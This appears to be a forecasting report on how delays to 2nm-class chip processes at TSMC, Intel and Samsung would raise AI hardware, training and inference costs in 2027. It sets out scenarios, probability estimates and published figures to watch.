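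Server processors depend more on the new processes than accelerators do. AMD's Venice uses N2 for its compute dies and TSMC's 6nm process for its input/output dies (Morgan, 2026, *The Rackscale AI System Roadmaps That AMD Is Using To Chase Money*). Its largest version has 256 cores, and AMD's top Venice processors do 1.8 times as much work as the equivalent models in the previous generation, Turin. AMD began shipping Venice for revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and cloud companies plan to rent it out from early 2027.

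Intel had launched Clearwater Forest, its first server processor on 18A, by July 2026 (Kovar 2026, *Intel CEO*). The largest version has 288 cores on 12 small compute dies. Small dies suit an immature process because fewer of them contain defects. At 0.4 defects per cm², a 0.5 cm² die would have a yield of 82%.

The two chips make up only part of the server processor market. Morgan estimates that processors based on designs from the British company Arm now account for around half of server shipments and revenue. Many of these are chips that cloud companies designed for their own use or that Nvidia builds into its racks. AMD and Intel share most of the other half, which also includes many of their older processors.

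Intel's supply is already tight. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports that Intel's data-centre revenue rose 78% in the third quarter and that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called increasing the supply of server processors an immediate priority. A system builder told Kovar in July that shortages of Intel components had not eased much, but he quoted lead times of six to eight weeks, which do not suggest a severe shortage.

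A shortage of host processors could hold back AI systems because accelerators can't run without them. Suppose one processor serves four accelerators, which cost about $72,000 each, including their share of the rack. A missing $15,000 processor would then idle about $290,000 worth of equipment. Buyers would pay far more than $15,000 to avoid that, and doubling the processor's price would add only about 5% to the cost of the whole system. Most accelerator owners would outbid ordinary server customers, who would wait longer or pay more.

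Buyers could also use an older processor, as OpenAI did when it chose Turin rather than Venice as the host for its first systems with its own accelerator. Turin works well when it only has to keep accelerators busy, but a buyer running agents would need 1.8 Turins to replace one Venice, along with more servers, memory and power. If CPUs made up a tenth of the cost of an agent's work, and a delay raised the cost of CPU time by 80%, the work would cost 8% more. That is a larger increase than the middle case for accelerators, but it applies only to companies that had planned to run their agents on Venice.

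The weak PC market offers some protection against a shortage of server processors. Intel and AMD make PC chips on the same processes as their new server processors, or plan to, so they could move wafers from PC chips to server processors if output fell short. Intel's revenue from PC and related chips fell 5% in the third quarter, and AMD expects PC shipments to drop further in 2027.

### How designers could respond

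The quickest response to a delay is to keep selling the older chip, as Nvidia did with Hopper in 2024. The chip is already designed and customers' software runs on it, but new supply still takes months. With 100 days in the factory and the 16 weeks that Epoch AI allows between logic die and shipment, an order placed in December 2026 would produce extra accelerators around July 2027, if TSMC had wafers to sell. AMD's older chip is the MI350, so AMD would again have to wait for 3nm capacity.

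Designers can also get more from a process they already use by adding silicon or changing the memory and packaging around it. A revision that keeps the same logic dies can be quick. AMD announced the MI450X in November 2026, less than four months after it presented the MI455X. Peddie (2026), in *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios*, reports that the new version has less memory but keeps the rack's throughput. AMD had a good reason to start with the memory, because at the reported price of $40 a gigabyte, the MI455X's 432 GB of HBM4 costs about $17,300, close to a quarter of each accelerator's share of the rack price.

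Adding logic takes longer. A company that started designing a larger package in December 2026 would be unlikely to ship it in volume before early 2028, because it would need new masks, test chips and cooling as well as more packaging capacity. Nvidia released the GB300 within about a year of the GB200, but it had planned the revision long before.

Moving a design to a different process is the slowest choice. Each process has its own rules for wire width and transistor spacing, so engineers have to lay out the chip again, check its timing and test new silicon. A reasonable guess is that this work would take a year to 18 months. Production would add about seven months, so a move begun in December 2026 would deliver chips in the second half of 2028. The MI455X's mix of processes would help AMD a little, because only the 2nm dies would need a new layout.

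Intel launched its Arrow Lake desktop processor on other companies' processes in October 2024, one month after cancelling 20A, the process planned for the consumer version. This does not contradict the estimate, because Intel could launch so soon only by having prepared the outside version well before the announcement. A designer can protect against delays in the same way by developing one chip for two processes, but has to pay for much of the engineering twice. It is too late to start doing this for the chips of 2027.

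AI may shorten some of this work and improve the result. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that AMD had sent a GPU design for manufacturing with changes that OpenAI's models had identified. OpenAI reported gains of up to 14% across power, performance and area. The top of that range is close to N2's 10 to 15% speed advantage over N3E, so better layouts on an older process could provide part of the improvement lost to a delay in the newer one. However, a design sent to the factory now is unlikely to reach buyers in volume before the end of 2027.

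## How to build cost ranges for a 12 to 18 month delay

A delay in a chip process can leave buyers with slower chips, create a shortage and change what parts cost. These effects overlap, so adding them up would count some of the impact twice. The method below combines them in six steps.

1. Choose one cost measure and one date. The worked example uses the price of a fixed amount of computing on accelerators sold in the last quarter of 2027.
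2. Name the process that slips and the milestone it misses.
3. Keep the conditional forecast, which gives the cost if the slip occurs, apart from the overall forecast, which weights that cost by the slip's probability.
4. Give each foundry its own distribution of slips, with a large chance of little or no slip and a long tail.
5. Combine the effects by counting lost computing power, then convert the total into a price once.
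6. Report a median and an 80% or 90% interval.

### The date and the milestone

The estimated wafer shortfall can double depending on whether it covers all of 2027 or only the last quarter. If TSMC stopped adding N2 lines at the end of 2026, it would make 11 to 20% fewer N2 wafers than planned for accelerators shipped during 2027. The shortfall would grow every month because TSMC had planned to keep adding lines. For accelerators that ship in the last quarter, TSMC has to finish the wafers between mid-June and early September. In the same simple model of N2's growth, 22% of those wafers would be missing if TSMC had planned to raise output 2.5-fold in 2027, and 36% if it had planned to triple output.

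The length of the pause matters little, because even a six-month pause would remove almost nine-tenths of the planned growth in the final quarter's wafers. An overall forecast for this date therefore has to include delays shorter than 12 months.

Which milestone is late matters as much. The forecast "2nm is a year late" could mean a delay in A16's first production, which hardly affects 2027, or in N2's yields, which could remove 40% of the large dies TSMC planned to make.

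### Slip probabilities from past ramps

In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo described two ways to predict how a project will go. A planner can take the inside view, adding up the time each step of the plan needs, or the outside view, looking at how similar projects turned out. The inside view tends to be too optimistic because a planner can't list everything that might go wrong. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later developed the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting and applied it to the costs of transport projects. The forecaster picks a class of comparable past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and decides where in that distribution the new project belongs.

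The natural comparison for N2 is TSMC's eight completed ramps. At least two of them reached normal yield or profit a year or more late, which gives a starting probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, that N2 will do the same. One of the eight started volume production at least a year late, but that rate no longer applies because N2 has already started.

A ramp already under way also supplies evidence of its own. N2 sold about 2.4 times as many wafers as N3 had at the same stage. Assume that such strong early growth is three times as likely in a ramp that will reach full output on time as in one that will be a year late. Bayes' rule then divides the odds of a late ramp by three:

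odds of a long slip = 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, or a probability of 10%

The factor of three is a judgement. A much larger factor would be hard to justify, because early sales are weak evidence of large-die yields and TSMC hasn't published those yields.

Three of Intel's five processes in the record were at least a year late or never arrived, which gives a starting probability of 60%. If the reported 40% cut in 18A's costs is twice as likely in an on-schedule ramp than in a delayed one, the probability falls to 43%, which the example rounds to 40%. Samsung has completed only three ramps, one of which had a severe yield problem, so the 40% probability assigned to it is little more than a guess.

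| Slip from the current schedule | TSMC N2 | Intel 18A | Samsung SF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 6 to 11 months | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 12 to 18 months | 4% | 15% | 15% |
| Over 18 months | 6% | 25% | 25% |

All of these figures are assumptions. The last row has more weight than the row above it because no completed ramp in the record was between nine and 19 months late. A forecast that covers only delays of 12 to 18 months would leave out the most likely outcome and the worst ones.

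### How uncertain next year's cost is without a delay

Costs can stray from the trend even when every factory opens on time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, offer a way to measure how far. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology, and the shock is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation K. The equation has no term that returns the cost to an old trend line, so after a bad year the best forecast starts from the new, higher cost.

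To predict the cost t years ahead, a forecaster estimates μ from m past yearly changes and extends it. The variance of the error is roughly:

error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

The first term grows because each year adds another shock. The second comes from error in the estimate of μ, the yearly rate, which accumulates with every year of the forecast. Having to estimate K as well multiplies the average squared error by a further (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5 and 1.15 when m is 16.

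Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 improving technologies, from transistors to beer. They used the data available at past dates to forecast later costs, then compared thousands of these forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicts. But good and bad years tended to come in runs, and a version of the model that left this out predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones.

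AI accelerators have too little history to estimate K reliably. Epoch AI has only two yearly changes in average price-performance, 23% and 91%, whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.31. Farmer and Lafond found similar values for transistors (0.24) and DRAM (0.38). They also found that K tends to be higher for technologies that improve faster, and their fitted line gives 0.26 for a technology whose price-performance improves by 37% a year.

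With K at 0.26 and 16 past changes, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.27 one year ahead. The 80% interval runs from 30% below the central forecast to 43% above it. On a 37% trend, computing that costs $1.00 today should cost 73 cents in a year, with an 80% interval from 51 cents to $1.04. The chance that it gets no cheaper is about one in eight. Doubling the variance to allow for persistence would raise the top of the interval to 66% above the central forecast.

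This range is much wider than Epoch AI's interval of 36 to 66% for the trend. Epoch AI's interval is for the average rate over three past years, so a forecaster who uses it as the range for next year's cost will be far too confident.

Experience curves, which tie cost to the total number of units ever made, are not much more accurate than curves that tie cost to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two and found that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of work on such models.

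Most of this uncertainty applies whether or not there is a delay, so it largely cancels when a forecaster divides the cost with a delay by the cost without one. The effect of a delay can therefore have a fairly narrow range even when the cost itself has a wide one.

### The inputs to a worked example

Suppose buyers plan to spend $100 on accelerators in the last quarter of 2027, with $10 of it going to 2nm-class chips. This 10% share is an assumption between the middle estimate of 6% for the whole year and the 20% that the last quarter might reach. If a dollar buys one unit of computing from older chips or 1.5 units from 2nm-class chips, the planned purchases provide 90 + 15 = 105 units.

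The example also assumes that:

- half the money intended for missing 2nm-class accelerators finds older ones at the planned price;
- a halt to N2's expansion removes 30% of the N2 wafers behind the quarter's chips;
- 2nm-class accelerators lose only half that percentage, because AMD can move wafers to them from PC processors;
- TSMC had planned one N2 wafer for every three N3 wafers;
- when other chips crowd onto 3nm, accelerators suffer a third of the cut they would take if TSMC reduced every order equally;
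- the price elasticity of demand, e, is 0.7.

The fifth assumption is the weakest. Accelerator designers can outbid phone companies for wafers, and packaging may limit their output before wafers do. Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for CoWoS packaging capacity at the end of 2026, compared with 65,000 to 75,000 a year earlier. That is fast growth, but N3 output has been growing quickly too.

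### Four scenarios

**No slip.** All 105 units arrive and the price stays on its planned path.

**If only 18A is late**, the only effect comes from Intel ordering more wafers from TSMC, because no accelerator in the example uses 18A. If those orders raised demand for N3 by 2%, sharing the shortage equally would leave each customer about 2% short. Accelerators bear a third of that shortage and lose 0.6 of their 90 units, or 0.6% of the total. The scarcity formula, (1 − loss)^(−1/e), gives a price rise of 0.8%.

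**If N2 growth and A16 are late**, TSMC keeps its existing N2 lines running but adds none in 2027. Buyers lose 15% of their 2nm-class accelerators, or 2.25 units, and get back 0.75 units by spending half the money meant for them on older chips. Phone makers also keep older 3nm chips in production. Because N3 is less dense than N2, demand for N3 rises by 11.5%, and sharing the shortage equally would leave each customer 10.3% short. Accelerators are cut by a third of that rate, 3.4%, and lose another 3.1 units. The total loss is 4.6 units, or 4.4%, and the price rises by 6.6%. A16's delay adds nothing to these figures because its first chips weren't due until about the end of 2027.

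**If all 2nm-class processes are late**, N2's expansion stops and its defect density stays at 0.3 per cm² instead of falling to 0.1. Each wafer then has 40% fewer working large dies and 18% fewer small ones than planned. 51% of the planned 2nm-class accelerators arrive (0.85 × 0.60), for a net loss of 4.9 units after buyers replace some of the missing ones with older chips. Intel's extra orders and the loss of N2 phone chips together raise demand for N3 by 18%, which reduces accelerator supply by another 4.6 units. The total loss is 9.1% and the price rises by 15%. The example adds nothing for Samsung because a customer that gave up on SF2 in 2027 could not redesign its chip for TSMC before the end of the year.

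| Scenario | Spending on late processes | Computing lost | e | Hardware cost (80% interval) | $59 million training run | Inference price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slip | 0% | 0% | 0.7 | no change | $59 million | no change |
| 18A late only | 0% | 0.6% | 0.7 | +1% (0 to 3%) | $59.5 million | +0.2% |
| N2 growth and A16 late | 10% | 4.4% | 0.7 | +7% (1 to 17%) | $63 million | +2% |
| All 2nm-class late | 10% | 9.1% | 0.7 | +15% (4 to 36%) | $68 million | +4% |

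Each figure in the training column is the cost of the share of the chips' lifetime that a run uses, assuming the company buys the chips in that quarter. A company that trains on chips it already owns would pay nothing extra.

Inference prices rise less because providers run models on old chips as well as new ones. In Dean's forecast, chips made in 2027 supply 60% of the computing in use at the end of that year. The percentage lost over the whole year is about half that lost in the last quarter, so the loss to all computing in use is only 0.3 times (60% × one half) the percentage in the "Computing lost" column. The inference figures in the table come from applying the scarcity formula to this smaller loss, on the assumption that providers pass on the whole rise in chip rents.

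These increases are small compared with the general fall in prices. If hardware follows the 37% trend and the other gains match what Gundlach and colleagues' data imply for science questions, a task that costs $1.00 today would cost about 20 cents at the end of 2027 without a delay. If every 2nm-class process were late, it would cost about 0.8 cents more.

### Comparison with the shift formula

The shift formula gives a cost ratio of 1.49 for a 12-month delay and 1.82 for an 18-month delay. The central ratios in the scenarios range from 1.00 to 1.15, and the top of the widest interval is 1.36, which is below the formula's ratio for a 12-month delay.

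The scenario method and the shift formula agree if the inputs are extreme enough. Suppose 2nm-class chips were expected to take all the spending, none of them arrived, and buyers could spend all the money on older chips. If the new chips offered 1.49 times the performance per dollar and e were 1, the scenario method would return 1.49. The results differ because N2 is already in production and roughly nine-tenths of the spending at the end of 2027 will probably go to other chips. A forecaster who prefers the shift formula would need to show that one of these two premises is wrong.

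### Which assumption matters most

Changing one input at a time in the scenario where everything is late gives these results:

| Assumption | Central value | Range | Rise in hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators' share of an equal cut in 3nm wafers | a third | none to all | 7% to 33% |
| Price elasticity | 0.7 | 1 to 0.5 | 10% to 21% |
| 2nm-class share of spending | 10% | 5% to 20% | 11% to 21% |
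| Money for missing chips that finds older ones | half | all to none | 11% to 19% |
| Performance per dollar of 2nm-class chips | 1.5 | 1.3 to 2 | 13% to 18% |
| N2 wafers missing after a halt in expansion | 30% | 22% to 36% | 13% to 16% |

The cost range depends most on which customers get TSMC's 3nm (N3) wafers, and far less on how many 2nm (N2) wafers the delay removes. A good estimate of how TSMC would divide N3 among its customers, or of whether packaging would limit accelerator supply before wafers do, would therefore narrow the range more than further research into TSMC's 2nm schedule.

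The 80% intervals come from the same exercise, with the ends of each range treated as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Each end changes the logarithm of the cost ratio by some amount. For example, giving accelerators the full 3nm cut raises the ratio from 1.146 to 1.326, a change of ln(1.326 ÷ 1.146) = 0.146. Squaring the six upward changes, adding them and taking the square root gives 0.173, so the top of the interval is 1.146 × exp(0.173) = 1.36. The downward changes give the bottom in the same way. In the 18A scenario, Intel's extra orders also vary, from zero to 5% of N3 demand.

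A Monte Carlo simulation can do this more exactly by drawing a random value for every input, calculating the result and repeating the process thousands of times. Epoch AI used this method to estimate how much of the world's chip supply AI designers use. It gave each uncertain input a triangular distribution and reported the median and a 90% interval.

Both approaches give too narrow a range if the inputs move together. In a severe shortage, buyers would find fewer older chips and might also cut their purchases less when prices rose. The top of the range should therefore probably be above 36%.

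### From the scenarios to an overall forecast

The overall forecast needs a probability for each scenario. N2 has a 20% chance of slipping by six months or more, and even a six-month slip would cause most of the damage that a longer one would by the end of 2027. The example assumes that this 20% consists of 6% for the scenario in which every process is late and 14% for the one in which N2's growth slips. In the remaining 80% of cases, 18A has a 40% chance of a long slip.

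| Scenario | Probability | Central rise | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slip that matters | 48% | 0% | 0 |
| 18A late only | 32% | 0.8% | 0.3 points |
| N2 growth and A16 late | 14% | 6.6% | 0.9 points |
| All 2nm-class late | 6% | 14.6% | 0.9 points |

On these assumptions, the risk of delay raises the expected cost of hardware at the end of 2027 by about 2%. The median rise is well under 1%, because a delay to 18A alone makes little difference. The 80% interval runs from zero to about 9%, and the 90% interval from zero to about 15%.

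A planner deciding how much computing to order needs the overall forecast of 2%, because quoting the conditional 15% without its 6% probability would alarm them needlessly. Someone testing whether a budget could cover a bad year needs the conditional forecast, because the 2% would understate the risk.

A range for the cost itself, not just the effect of a delay, must also include the trend's uncertainty. Computing that costs $1 today would cost 73 cents with no delay and 84 cents if every process were late. With every process late, the 80% interval runs from about 58 cents to $1.25. This interval may be slightly too wide because past delays already contribute to K.

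### Common errors

**Counting the same lost chips twice.** A missing 2nm-class accelerator leaves buyers with a worse mix of chips and less computing in total. The exposure formula measures the worse mix and the scarcity formula measures the lost computing, but multiplying their results would count the worse mix twice. The 105 units already count each 2nm-class chip at 1.5 times the value of an older one, so the loss of 9.1% includes the mix. In the scenario with every process late, multiplying would wrongly add 2.4% and raise the total from 15% to 17%. Adding a higher production cost would be a similar mistake in a shortage, when the price depends on what the last buyer will pay.

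Delays at TSMC, Intel and Samsung are not fully independent, because all three buy their EUV machines from one company, ASML of the Netherlands, and share many other suppliers. An export ban, an earthquake or a shortage of one part could delay all three, and TSMC already calls the supply of tools tight. If the delays were independent, the chance that all three foundries were late would be 20% × 40% × 40%, or about 3%. The example uses 6% to allow for shared causes, though nobody has enough data to estimate the figure properly. In a simulation, a forecaster can represent the shared risk by first drawing one random number for the toolmakers and letting it affect every foundry's delay.

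Forecasters can mistake first production for full output. N3 started production on time, but its profits came late. A forecaster who took the on-time start as proof of a normal ramp would have missed that. Forecasters could just as easily make the opposite mistake in 2027 by reading too much into a later start for A16, which would make headlines but hardly change the supply of AI chips.

Holding memory prices fixed would leave out an effect that could easily be larger than that of a late process. A 60% rise in the price of HBM3E would add 5% to 27% to the price of a B200, depending on whether Nvidia keeps its percentage margin. A delay to logic chips would also ease memory prices somewhat, because each MI455X that AMD can't build leaves 432 GB of HBM unsold, more than two B200s use.

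**Leaving demand fixed.** At an elasticity of 0.7, if buyers wanted 10% more computing at every price, the price would rise by 15%, the same increase as in the scenario where every 2nm-class process is late. A delay can also change demand if it leads AI companies to postpone data centres. *GATE* allows for such responses by calculating investment together with the path of AI progress, instead of taking investment as given. Its optional uncertainty module also lets investors revise their beliefs as they see results. A simple spreadsheet can't do this, but it can include one case with strong demand and one with weak demand.

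### Figures to watch during 2027

TSMC reports quarterly results in the middle of January, April, July and October, including each process's share of wafer revenue. N2's share multiplied by total revenue is a better indicator than the share alone, which can fall just because other processes sell well.

TSMC expects revenue of $52.3 to $54.3 billion in the last quarter of 2026, according to 张. If N2 wafer output keeps growing at the steady rate in the simple model, N2 would bring in about $5.2 billion of that, or 10%. A share of 7% would mean N2 revenue hadn't grown since the third quarter.

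It will be too early to tell from the January and April figures whether the 2027 expansion has halted, because N2 revenue would be similar either way. The difference would be clear by the second quarter, when N2 should bring in $7.1 to $8.2 billion at constant wafer prices if the expansion is on schedule and about $6 billion if it stopped at the end of 2026. TSMC will publish the second-quarter figure in mid-July, roughly eight weeks before the last useful wafers for 2027 have to be ready.

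| Published figure | Latest value | On schedule | Would count as a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2 revenue in the second quarter of 2027 | $3.7 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $7.1 to $8.2 billion | About $6 billion or less |
| N2's drag on TSMC's gross margin | 3 to 4 points, with N2 at about 10% of revenue | 3 to 4 points, with N2 at 20% | 6 to 8 points, with N2 at 20% |
| TSMC's forecast of N2-family capacity growth in 2027 | More than double | The same or higher | Double or less |
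| N2P volume production | Due in the second half of 2026 | Start confirmed in January | Start moved to the second half of 2027 |
| First new N3 fab in Tainan | Due in the first half of 2027 | Production by June | Start moved to 2028 |
| 18A yields at Intel's cost target | Due by the end of 2026 | Confirmed in the first results of 2027 | Target moved to the end of 2027 or later |

If N2 grew to 20% of TSMC's revenue and was still 30 to 40 points less profitable than other work, it would lower the company's margin by 6 to 8 points. If it still lowered the margin by only 3 to 4 points at that share, the profitability gap would have halved. TSMC also expects new overseas fabs to lower its margin by 3 to 4 points over the next few years, up from nearly 2 in 2026, so a forecaster using the margin row has to subtract that effect before attributing the rest of a decline to N2.

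The division of 3nm wafers matters most, so TSMC's revenue split by customer type is also worth following. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing made up 68% of revenue and phones 21%. If phone revenue grew faster than high-performance computing revenue for two quarters while N2 revenue stalled, phone makers would probably be keeping their 3nm wafers, and the central assumption of a third would be too low.

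TSMC's monthly revenue is a poor guide to whether N2 production is falling short. TSMC (2026) reported that revenue in August 2026 was 10.1% higher than in July. If N2 supplied a tenth of revenue and fell 20% short, total revenue would drop by only 2%, which is too little to notice when monthly changes can be that large.

When a figure crosses its threshold, the forecaster should change the probability by an amount chosen in advance. Suppose N2 revenue of $6 billion in the second quarter would be five times as likely if the expansion had slipped than if it had stayed on schedule. That result would raise the odds of a slip from 1:4 to 5:4, and the probability from 20% to 56%. There would still be a 44% chance that the weak quarter had another cause, such as customers delaying their orders or TSMC shipping late from stock.
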